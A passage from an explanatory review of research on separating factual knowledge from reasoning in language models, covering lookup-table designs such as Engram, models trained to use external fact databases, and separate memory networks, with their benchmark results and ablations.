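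A table with a separate row for every possible three-token sequence would need almost a million billion rows. Engram uses a much smaller table and finds the row with a hash of the token numbers, so some phrases must share rows. To limit the confusion, it applies eight different hashes to each sequence, each with its own table. "Alexander the Great" may share one row with a phrase from tax law, but the two are very unlikely to share all eight. Engram looks up two sequences at once, so it retrieves 16 rows, which it joins end to end into a single vector, e.

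These rows are the same whatever the rest of the text is about, so the model also computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well they suit the context:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

Here h is the main network's vector for the current token, d is the number of entries in h, and W_K is a trained matrix that turns the retrieved rows into a key. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 3 gives a gate of about 0.95, and a score of −3 about 0.05. Because h has already passed through at least one attention layer, it carries some information about the earlier text.

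A second trained matrix, W_V, turns the rows into a contribution to the main network:

h′ = h + α W_V e

The model also makes a small adjustment using the contributions at neighbouring tokens. The ordinary layers then process h′ like any other vector.

Cheng and colleagues published examples of the gate's values. The gate opened at the last word of "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and also of "By the way". Their model computes eight gates for each token, and the researchers showed the ones that best matched recognisable phrases because not all of them had a clear pattern.

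Looking up rows by the words in the text limits what the table can supply. The question "Who was Aristotle's most famous pupil?" doesn't contain Alexander's name, so the model doesn't retrieve the rows for it. The main network has to produce the name some other way, perhaps with help from the rows for "famous pupil". The entry for "By the way" holds no fact about the world, so the table is at least partly a dictionary of phrases.

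### A comparison with equal numbers of parameters

To test the design, Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Each layer of the first model had 72 experts, which are small feed-forward networks, and used six of them per token. The second model had only 55 experts per layer, and the 5.7 billion parameters this saved went into an Engram table attached to layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both models used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model had a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

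| Test | No table | 5.7-billion-parameter table | 18.5-billion-parameter table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (closed-book trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
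| PopQA (closed-book, often on obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| CCPM (matching classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU, but the detailed results show 3.0. The 3.4-point gain was on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.

With the smaller table, scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, both of which ask closed-book questions. The PopQA gain is too small to mean anything with one training run per model. If the table's main benefit had been better storage for facts, the closed-book scores should have improved most. The largest gain of all was in matching poetry, where entries for short sequences of words may be especially useful.

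### Why reasoning improved more than recall

The small gain in recall fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model's capacity for facts depends mostly on its total number of parameters, which was the same for these two models. Experts can also store facts, so replacing some of them with a table changes where facts can be stored but adds little capacity. The 18.5-billion-parameter table added more capacity, and the PopQA score rose to 21.2.

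Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the table leaves the network with less to do. They cite an analysis by Ghandeharioun and colleagues of how an ordinary model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector at "Wales" stood for a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it stood for a royal title, and it didn't stand for Diana herself until layer 6. If a lookup can identify the phrase at once, the model has more layers left for the rest of the problem.

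Two measurements support this. When the researchers applied each model's final output step to vectors from its earlier layers, the model with the table got close to its final prediction at an earlier layer than the other model did. When they compared the two models' internal vectors, layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to about layer 12 of the other. But they made this comparison at the last token of names, where a lookup should save the most work, so it doesn't measure how many layers the table saves in the middle of a mathematical argument.

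The table may also free attention from assembling phrases, leaving more of it for distant parts of the text. To test this fairly, Cheng and colleagues took the Engram model from an earlier point in training, when its error matched the other model's final error, and trained both on long texts. The Engram model then scored 97.0% on finding several items hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the other model. On following a chain of variable assignments, the scores were 87.2% and 77.0%.

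Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results in *FactorEngram*, where they built their own version of Engram to compare with a rival design. In the hardest of their three tests of finding hidden items, adding Engram lowered a 340-million-parameter model's score from 22.1% to 15.0% and a 1-billion-parameter model's from 25.7% to 16.6%. Their models were much smaller and weren't mixtures of experts, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But evidently not every model gets better at using long texts when it has such a table.

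Both proposed savings are possible even if facts stay in the main weights. If the table identified Alexander early on and all the facts about him remained in the model's experts, the later layers would still have less to compute.

### The best size for the table

In a separate experiment with smaller models, Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the number used per token fixed, and varied how they divided the remaining, inactive parameters between experts and the table. As the table's share grew, the model's error on new text fell and then rose. In models of 9.9 billion parameters, the error was 1.7248 with no table and 1.7109 with about a fifth of the inactive parameters in the table. The best share was 20–25% at both model sizes they tried. With about 60% in the table, the model was no better than one without a table.

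The improvement of 0.0139 means a rise of about 1.4% in the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token. The curve would be flat if table entries and experts were interchangeable. It is not, so the two kinds of parameter must do partly different jobs. The researchers' explanation is that a model with too small a table wastes layers rebuilding fixed phrases, while one with too few experts lacks the means to compute things that depend on context.

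The curve measures prediction error, so it is still an uncertain guide to a model's abilities. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that enlarging such a table kept lowering the error after benchmark accuracy had levelled off. Among designs with the same number of parameters, the one with the lowest error was also not the one with the highest accuracy.

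### Switching the table off

Once the 26.7-billion-parameter model was trained, Cheng and colleagues set its table's output to zero and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its original score on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge".

The result fits that conclusion, but the researchers themselves warn that removing the table creates a mismatch with training. The main network had never run without the table, and all its later layers had adapted to vectors that included the table's contribution. Removing the table therefore disrupts the network as well as deleting whatever the table stored. Without the table, the model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score, which leaves it at about 15. A model with only 4.1 billion parameters that the researchers trained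 on the same data without a table scored 33.0. Either the larger model's remaining 21 billion parameters hold remarkably few facts, or they hold facts the model can't reach without the table.

Under the second possibility, the table might identify "Alexander the Great" in layer 2 while later layers store facts about him. Removing the table would then leave those layers without a clear signal of whom the text is about. The facts would be intact but inaccessible, like those that Calderon and colleagues found models could recall only after thinking. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because a model can copy a name from a passage without access to any facts about the person.

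Cheng and colleagues focused on factual knowledge and reading comprehension because the ablation affected the first most and the second least, which made the results easiest to distinguish from noise. This choice also maximizes the contrast and leaves out the reasoning tasks in between, so we can't tell from the ablation how much the gain on BBH depended on having the table available when the model answered.

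The study also lacked a reverse ablation, which would remove some of the experts to see whether reading or logic suffers while recall survives. The result is therefore only a single dissociation, which could arise because recall is easier to damage. When Jin and colleagues pruned ordinary models, closed-book recall was also the first ability to fail. A fairer test would use a model sometimes trained without its table, because its later layers would have adapted to working with and without it.

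*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) repeated the ablation in much smaller models. Factual recall again fell more than reading comprehension, but the effect was only about a tenth as large.

### How much network a table can replace

Kocur asked how much larger an ordinary model must be to predict text as well as a model with a table. The table design, Chorus, also looks up hashed sequences of two and three tokens, but adds the results to the model's input and to the attention values in half its layers. Kocur trained models with 16 million to 349 million parameters on Polish texts printed before 1918. In the main comparison, the table and its supporting parts roughly doubled the number of parameters.

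The models also answered 688 quiz questions, choosing each answer from a long list of candidates. The table below gives the percentage they got right.

| Network size | Size of an ordinary model with the same error | Quiz: ordinary model | Quiz: with Chorus | Quiz: Chorus with tables zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.34 times larger | 7.6 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 47 million | 1.29 times larger | 12.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
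| 107 million | 1.20 times larger | 16.1 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| 204 million | 1.18 times larger | 23.0 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| 349 million | 1.16 times larger | 23.3 | 24.0 | 6.7 |

Each parameter that Chorus added was equivalent to 0.31 ordinary parameters in the smallest model and only 0.14 in the largest. Enlarging a table helped less once it was already very large. A 47-million-parameter network with a table that brought the total to 1.07 billion parameters still had a higher error than an ordinary model with 107 million. The advantage of a table is that it adds many parameters with little extra computation per token. Models with these tables trained 3–11% faster than ordinary models with the same error.

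Kocur also showed that such comparisons can easily mislead when both kinds of model use the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Choosing the best rate for each kind separately reduced the table's benefit at 47 million parameters by about a third.

The quiz is especially relevant to the ablation of Engram. At 349 million parameters, models with and without tables knew about the same number of facts, but zeroing the tables cut the score from 24.0% to 6.7%. So when a table is available, training makes recall depend on it even if the model knows no more as a result. This gives the separation view some support, though Kocur notes that zeroing the tables also changes the input to every layer, so part of the drop may again come from disruption. The results come from one unusual collection of texts and quite small models.

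Gains also shrank as models grew in Yang and colleagues' version of Engram. At 340 million parameters, it raised average accuracy on a set of common benchmarks from 48.1% to 49.1%. At 1 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy only from 55.6% to 55.8%, even with a table of about 2 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues think its gate limits Engram, because it can only turn a whole entry up or down. For example, the entry for "the bank" has to cover both rivers and finance, and the gate can't select one meaning. Their alternative builds entries from shared components, each with its own gate. It did much better than Engram at finding hidden items in long texts, but at 1 billion parameters its average accuracy on the benchmarks was no higher.

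### Changing facts through the table

If facts depend on the table, it should be possible to correct them there without changing the main weights. This is difficult because the table's entries belong to phrases. "Alex works at" and "the employer of Alex" retrieve different rows, while the row for a common phrase such as "of Alex" may serve facts about many people.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, deal with both problems. To change Alex's employer from Lab M to Lab N, their method first has the model write several versions of the request. It then searches for one change to the retrieved vector at the last token of Alex's name that makes the model answer "Lab N" to all of them. Finally, it divides this change among the entries that the different versions use, by choosing the updates u_j that minimise

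Σ_p (Σ_j A_pj u_j − b_p)² + Σ_j λ_j u_j²

where b_p is the change that version p of the request needs, A_pj is 1 if that version uses entry j and 0 otherwise, and λ_j is a penalty on altering entry j. Short or common phrases get a higher penalty because unrelated text is more likely to use them.

Suppose one request needs a change of 1 and uses two entries, a rare one with a penalty of 0.1 and a common one with a penalty of 0.9. The best solution changes the rare entry by about 0.83 and the common one, which other text depends on, by only 0.09. Together they supply 0.92 of the change.

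Cai and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits on each of two standard test sets. The table shows percentage scores for the new answer to the original request, the new answer to reworded requests, and unrelated questions.

| Method | CounterFact: original | CounterFact: reworded | CounterFact: unrelated | ZsRE: original | ZsRE: reworded | ZsRE: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
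| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| MoEEdit, which edits experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning the entries at the subject's name, one wording | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

EngramEdit's clearest advantage is with reworded requests. It also preserved nearly all unrelated answers on CounterFact. On ZsRE, however, its score for unrelated questions fell from 41.6% to 38.3%, while fine-tuning and MoEEdit raised theirs. Cai and colleagues point out that this score also counts questions the model used to get wrong, so part of the other methods' advantage comes from new correct answers. They found that EngramEdit kept most of the answers that had been right. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved an entry that the edits had changed, so sharing entries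 between phrases probably accounts for much of the damage.

The model could also reason with its new facts. On questions that required combining several facts, EngramEdit did about as well as fine-tuning when the model answered immediately, and was nearly three times as accurate as the best rival method when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The written steps contain the names that retrieve the edited entries, so the model can retrieve facts partway through that it could not retrieve from the original question alone.

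After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability. The largest drop was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. This makes sense for a memory that depends on wording, since an edit can change the entries for one sentence but not those for the other.

Switching off the altered entries for one fact almost completely undid that edit, while switching off the same number of other entries had no effect. The new fact therefore depends on the table, but this doesn't show that the old fact was stored there. The same is true of edits guided by causal tracing.

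All these experiments used one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which adds its retrieved entries together without Engram's gate. Cai and colleagues extended their equations to gated tables but didn't edit a model with a gated table.

### Writing personal facts into the table

Li tried using the table differently, to store facts about one user of an assistant. DeepSeek had released code for Engram but no trained model, so Li trained four small ones, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. In Li's example, a user called Maya has a cardiologist named Dr. Elena Vasquez. The end of a phrase such as "my cardiologist is" retrieves about 16 rows of the table, and the method adjusts those rows until the model continues with the right name.

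The usual way to write such facts into weights is LoRA, the small trained add-on from the first section. On text unrelated to the users, Li found that LoRA more than tripled the model's error, while the edited rows left it unchanged to four decimal places. Within the test sentences, the edits had an effect only at the phrase that triggered them, where they raised the gate from 0.02 to 0.99. The edited rows for a hundred facts took up about 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for a LoRA.

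Recall was less reliable. With 100 facts in the table and questions that used the stored wording, one model's first choice for the next token was right 68% of the time. Searching a list of the same facts did better. If the wording changed, the lookup missed completely unless Li had also stored the fact under the new wording. When Li did this for 16 facts with four rewordings each, the model got 96.9% right, compared with 75% for the best search method. With 1,000 facts active at once, accuracy fell to about 35% or less. Storing each fact separately prevented the drop, so the facts were interfering with one another.

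The table also can't connect one fact with another. After Li stored the name of a user's doctor, the model could answer "who is my doctor" but not "where does my doctor work", unless the doctor's workplace was also stored under suitable words. Li therefore added a single LoRA, trained on other people's facts and shared by all users, to supply the reasoning. On indirect questions, this combination was on average 5.6 times as accurate as a separate LoRA for each user. This division between facts and reasoning works, but Li built it in by deciding what each part would learn.

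Li tested models that have an early lookup and a later one. Facts written into the early lookup appeared in the output only about a quarter of the time, because the layers above it altered the result. Yet when Cheng and colleagues trained models with a single Engram lookup, placing it in layer 2 of 12 reduced the error most. An early lookup is thus the most useful in training, though it is a poor place from which to supply an answer. These results fit the idea that ordinary training fills an early lookup mainly with entries that identify names and phrases for the layers above.

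### Lookup tables in released models

By autumn 2026, two prominent developers had put such tables into large models. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion more in Engram. *Let the Gate Decide* reports that the lookups are in the second and fifteenth blocks, as in the 26.7-billion-parameter research model. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, likewise describes two large tables with hashed addresses and a gate.

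Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in lookup tables, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The model uses the tables at a single layer near the start. Tables hold about 26% of all parameters in DeepSeek's model and 29% in Qwen's, both a little above the share that worked best in Cheng and colleagues' small experiments.

Low cost is a strong reason to use lookup tables. The addresses depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from cheap ordinary memory while the first layers are running. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two small models in this way, the models slowed by less than 3%. Qwen's tables also stay off the specialised chips that run the rest of the model.

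The published comparisons don't show what the tables contribute, because both developers also changed other parts of the architecture. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats a predecessor with 397 billion parameters on eight of 14 benchmarks. DeepSeek reports that its new base model matches the knowledge and reasoning of a model three times its size, but it attributes part of the improvement to better training data. Even with 196 billion table parameters, DeepSeek's model trails the largest models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

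## Models trained to keep facts outside their main weights

DeepSeek and Qwen let training determine what their lookup tables held, so nothing stopped the main weights from learning the same facts. Other researchers have tried to set the division in advance. Some changed the training error so that memorising a marked fact does not reduce it. Others froze an ordinary model and trained a second network as its memory. Only those who changed the training error tried to keep facts out of the main weights from the start, which is the hardest test of separation.

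### Why retrieval alone leaves facts in the weights

In 2020, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced kNN-LM, an early model with an external store. While a trained language model reads a large body of text, the system saves the model's internal vector at each position, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the saved vectors closest to the current one, combines their tokens into a second prediction, and mixes that with the model's own. The store takes up nearly 500 gigabytes for a collection of about 100 million tokens and 40 terabytes for 5 billion, according to *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025).

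kNN-LM attaches its store after the network has finished its ordinary training, so the network has already memorised whatever it could. REALM (2020) and RETRO (2022) instead retrieve text during training, and RETRO feeds the retrieved passages into the network through extra attention. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, credit this approach with reducing memorisation, though it probably doesn't eliminate it. Training stores little of what the context already supplies, but when the search retrieves the wrong passage, the network still predicts the answer poorly, and training stores the answer in the weights as usual.

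Houliston and colleagues' small models memorised answers they could have looked up when there were few answers to learn, so even a perfect database may not be enough to keep facts out of a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues note that when developers add retrieval only after training, the model typically falls back on its internal knowledge, which the user can't control.

### Leaving the answer out of the training error

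Zhao and colleagues, at Cornell University, call their alternative a Limited Memory Language Model, or LMLM. They define a fact as a link from an entity and a relation to a value. For the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birth date", the value is August 15, 1769. Before training starts, an annotating model goes through the text, copies such facts into a database, and inserts a lookup in front of each one. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" then becomes:

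Napoleon was born on (Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The brackets and the arrow stand for special markers. The model trains on this longer sentence, but the training error skips part of it.

| Part of the sentence | Does it count towards the error? | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary prediction of text |
| The opening marker, "Napoleon", "birth date" and the arrow | Yes | When to look something up, and how to word the query |
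| The returned date and the closing marker | No | Nothing directly |
| The date in the sentence itself | Yes | To copy the returned value |

In symbols, the error is

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and m_t is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker and 1 everywhere else.

The date appears twice, and leaving the first copy out of the error avoids training the model to memorise it. When the model reaches that copy, the date isn't yet in the context, so the model could predict it only if it had memorised it. If the first copy counted towards the error, each of the eight passes through the training text would store the date more firmly in the weights. By the second copy, the date is already in the context, so training on it stores very little.

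Once trained, the model writes the query itself. Software then searches the database for the entry with the most similar wording, inserts its value, and lets the model continue. If no entry is similar enough, the lookup fails, and the software can detect the failure.

Language models did the annotation. GPT-4o marked facts in 1,000 documents, and a second model helped filter out the worst tenth of them. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, learned from the rest and then marked the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million database entries.

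### Factual accuracy and general language ability

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 124 million to 382 million parameters. They also trained ordinary models of the same designs on the same text, without lookups. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), reports two tests of factual accuracy. In one, the model writes short biographies and is scored on the percentage of its claims that a trusted source supports. In the other, T-REx, the model fills in the fact missing from a statement.

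| Model | Biographies | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 176 million parameters | 10.1 | 46.3 |
| LMLM, 176 million | 30.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary, 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM, 382 million, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The larger LMLM performed nearly as well as Llama 2, which has 18 times as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favors the LMLM, because it learned only from Wikipedia, while Llama 2 learned from much broader text. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model using ordinary retrieval, with four Wikipedia articles pasted into its context, scored 75.8% on T-REx, compared with 58.7% for the LMLM of that size, but it did worse than the LMLM on biographies.

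In an ablation that switched off the database, the LMLM scored only slightly below the ordinary model on biographies. But the ordinary model was right just 14% of the time, so there was little knowledge for the masking to keep out of the LMLM's weights. The T-REx result is more informative. The LMLM scored 13.5 points below the ordinary model, so its weights seem to hold fewer facts. It still completed 38.5% of the statements, either from memory or by guessing correctly.

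LMLMs also predicted new Wikipedia text better than ordinary models, even when the measure counted the queries they had to write. They did about as well as ordinary models on five tests of general language understanding. We would expect this if the separation view is right, but the tests involve tasks like choosing the most plausible ending to a story, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as a "sanity check". None requires a long chain of reasoning, which models this small can't manage.

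### Forgetting by deletion

If a fact is only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a standard test with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on these authors using the LMLM method, then deleted the database entries for ten of them, or 5% of the data.

If the facts about the ten authors have been fully removed from a model, it should behave like one that was never trained on them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a second model without those authors and compared the two with a statistical test, which found no significant difference (p > 0.05). The first model's other abilities were unchanged. The strongest competing method, NPO, retrains the weights to suppress the unwanted answers, but it also removed some of the knowledge the model was supposed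 to keep.

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none, but another measurement supports the same conclusion. During ordinary fine-tuning, the error on the authors' details fell quickly, which means the weights were learning them. With masking, the error stayed high throughout.

The deletion worked under favourable conditions, since nobody had written about these authors before and the annotator processed all the text about them. A real person's birthplace may also appear in sentences that the annotator missed. The model would learn the birthplace from those sentences and store it in its weights, and deleting the database entry would not remove it from there.

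### Queries that nobody can read

The LMLM database stores facts only as an entity, a relation and a value, and a lookup can fail because the model words the relation differently. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not require this format. When the model needs a fact, it produces a single marker, and its internal vector at that point serves as the query. The system finds the most similar vector in an index and inserts the text stored with it, such as a date, a name or a phrase like "American silent comedy film".

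Training has to teach the model to produce useful queries. For every marked piece of text, an annotating model writes a question that the text answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The network turns this question into a vector too. If f is the vector at the marker and q the vector of the matching question, training increases

log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · q_k / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and τ is 0.07. Because τ is so small, slight differences in similarity count heavily. A question with a dot product of 0.8 gets about 17 times the weight of one with 0.6. A second term does the same in the other direction, from question to marker. The questions are needed only for training, and the returned text is again left out of the error.

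Feldman and colleagues trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters. In their most ambitious run, they trained the 360-million-parameter model on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, with Wikipedia added near the end. The table compares that model with an ordinary one trained on the same text. All the stored facts in this comparison come from Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary with retrieved passages | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with lookups blocked |
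|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 18.9 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 86.4 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM did best on questions about rare subjects, while ordinary retrieval did better on TriviaQA and T-REx. The researchers note that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is higher than the leaderboard score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. But the benchmark is meant to measure what a model knows without help, and Co-LMLM, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5, could look up facts in an external store.

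On the five language tests, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%. Co-LMLM scored 2.3 points higher than the ordinary model on common-sense questions and 2.3 points lower on easy school science. If the mixture view is right, we should expect a loss in science, but this one is small and comes from a single pair of models. When trained on a smaller text, Wikipedia alone, the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%, where guessing would give about 31%.

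Dropping the fixed pattern makes the system harder to inspect. An LMLM's query is text, so a log would show that the model looked up Napoleon's date of birth, whereas a Co-LMLM's query is a list of numbers. When someone asked for the director of a film called *The Photo*, Co-LMLM returned a cinematographer, Philip Tannura, and the researchers could only infer that the word "Photo" had misdirected the search. The returned text is still readable, and each entry points to its source document, but an entry may contain only "June 1952", which means little without the source.

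To measure how readable queries affect performance, Feldman and colleagues trained a variant of the model that writes its queries in words. The variant scored 15.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9% for the original, and took 13 times as long to form each query.

Both kinds of query depend on the model recognising that it needs a fact, and it sometimes fails to do so even when the question asks for that fact directly. Asked for the screenwriter of the film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the year, the genre and the director but never the screenwriter. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, 12 of the 45 errors came from failing to look up the needed fact, 32 from retrieving the wrong text, and one from misusing the right text. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 PopQA answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

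### A second network that imitates a retriever

MLP Memory replaces kNN-LM's huge store with a network trained to predict what the store would return. Wei and colleagues run the nearest-neighbour search once over the whole training text and save the next-word predictions it produces. They then train a stack of feed-forward layers to produce the same predictions from the main model's internal vector. A memory with 1 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 40 terabytes for the store it imitates, and the system starts answering 2.5 times sooner than one that retrieves documents.

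The main model stays frozen, and the two networks meet only in their predictions:

p(w) = λ p_mem(w) + (1 − λ) p_base(w)

Here w is a candidate for the next token, p_mem and p_base are the probabilities that the memory and the main model give it, and λ is the memory's share of the combined probability. Suppose the main model gives a company's former director a probability of 0.5 and the current one 0.2, while the memory gives them 0.05 and 0.9. With λ = 0.4, the former director ends up with 0.32 and the current one with 0.48, so the most likely answer changes from the former director to the current one.

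With Mistral-7B as the main model, Wei and colleagues report an average relative gain of 12.3% on five sets of factual questions and a gain of 5.2 points on nine general language tasks. They chose λ, which controls the memory's influence, separately for each task. This helps protect general ability, because they could reduce the memory's influence wherever it hurt performance.

The same laboratory, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then trained much larger memories, of up to 6.9 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Memory Decoder at Scale*). Adding the largest one to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34. Pythia-12B, which has many more parameters than the two combined, scored 37.24. Scores rose most on tasks that depend on knowledge. On easy school science, which the researchers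 class as a general task, matching memories added only 0.6 points to the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points to that of a 2.8-billion-parameter one.

They conclude that scaling the memory can be more efficient than scaling the main model. But this memory is a complete transformer that starts as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, reads the whole context and predicts the next token. It has about 17 times as many parameters as the model it assists, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the reasoning each one does. The comparison is better evidence for combining two language models than for separating facts from reasoning.

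Smaller memories for particular subjects seem more practical. Each has 1.7 billion parameters, and they raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores by 18.0 points in biology, 9.0 in law and 3.0 in finance. Developers can swap one memory for another without changing the main weights.

### Two attempts to improve the mixture

A memory trained separately from the main model can make predictions worse when the two are combined. Suppose the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.01, while the memory gives the wrong one a probability of 1. If the memory's weight, λ, is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.505 for the wrong answer and 0.475 for the right one. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that once λ exceeds one half, a memory that gives an answer a probability of 1 can override any prediction by the main model.

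Their system, ResMem, trains the memory as a correction instead. The main model first reads each training passage together with retrieved evidence, and the researchers save its predictions. The memory then learns what to add to the scores the main model gives without the evidence, so that the sum matches the saved predictions. The memory has little to learn where the main model is already right. ResMem spoiled 21% fewer correct answers than MLP Memory and corrected 11% more wrong ones. But the overall gain was small, with exactly correct answers on five sets of questions rising from 25.9% to 26.7%.

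*Deep Fusion Memory* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds the memory earlier in the model's computation. A memory network predicts 16 vectors from the preceding text, and four of the main model's layers read them through attention, so later layers can use the information before the model predicts the next word.

| Average over six sets of factual questions | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 13.6 | 22.7 |
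| With a retrieved passage | 23.4 | 20.9 |
| Further training of all weights on Wikipedia | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| MLP Memory | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Deep Fusion Memory | 27.2 | 26.5 |

Four of the six question sets require several facts for each answer, and Deep Fusion Memory improved both models' scores on all four. This suggests that a model can reason with the facts such a memory supplies. But with the memory, Qwen's score on one set of simpler questions fell from 41.8% to 39.5%. Training all of Qwen's weights further on the same encyclopedia lowered its average score by 7.6 points, which fits the argument from interference.

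In another experiment, the researchers trained separate memories on code, mathematics and law, and the average score across these subjects rose by 4.4 to 6.5 points. A network trained on worked mathematics can store methods as well as facts, and nothing in its training limits it to facts.

### A small reasoning model without a store

If reasoning needs few facts, a small network trained on little text should reason well even without an external memory. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion different tokens for about $1,500, while comparable open models were trained on 100 to 900 times as many tokens. The model has one module that updates often and another that updates rarely, but these divide the computation on a single problem, and neither is a store of facts.

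HRM-Text scored 84.5% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, 56.2% on competition mathematics and 60.7% on the MMLU exam questions. It was trained only on tasks with their answers, and the task text doesn't count towards the error, just as part of the text doesn't in an LMLM. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, leaving the task out of the error raised the GSM8K score from 48.4% to 69.8% and the MMLU score from 40.6% to 47.7%, so a model can gain a lot from not having to predict text that its users will supply.

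This shows that school mathematics doesn't require the breadth of facts found in trillions of tokens. It is weaker evidence about how few facts a model would need. At 2 bits per parameter, the upper limit that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a billion parameters could still hold about 42 million of their invented biographies. An MMLU score of 60.7% also requires a fair amount of knowledge, and the main comparisons include no open-ended closed-book test like TriviaQA, so they don't measure how much the model knows. No one removed facts from the training text to test whether reasoning suffered.

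### The designs under the four tests

HRM-Text has no separate store to remove or replace, but the other designs can go through all four tests from the first section.

| Test | LMLM and Co-LMLM | Separate memory networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Factual scores drop sharply without the store, in most cases below those of an ordinary model, but some factual ability remains | Removing the memory gives back the original model with all its facts |
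| Replacing the store | Deleting entries works for invented authors, and Co-LMLM can use a larger index without retraining | Developers can swap the memory for a whole subject, but not a single fact |
| Editing one fact | Simple for one entry, harder when several entries repeat the fact | Requires more training or a knowledge-editing method |
| Adding facts without loss of skill | New entries change no weights | The main weights are safe, but a new memory can spoil correct answers |

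The LMLM designs pass more of these tests, mainly because their store is text. But the ablation shows only a single dissociation, since nobody has removed part of the main network to see whether reasoning fails while lookups still work.

Editing a fact also takes more than changing one row. Co-LMLM builds its index from every marked place in the text, so a director named in 50 articles has 50 entries, and the old name could resurface from any entry the editor missed. In an LMLM, "director of" and "company run by" are different relations, so correcting one doesn't correct the other.

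### What counts as a fact

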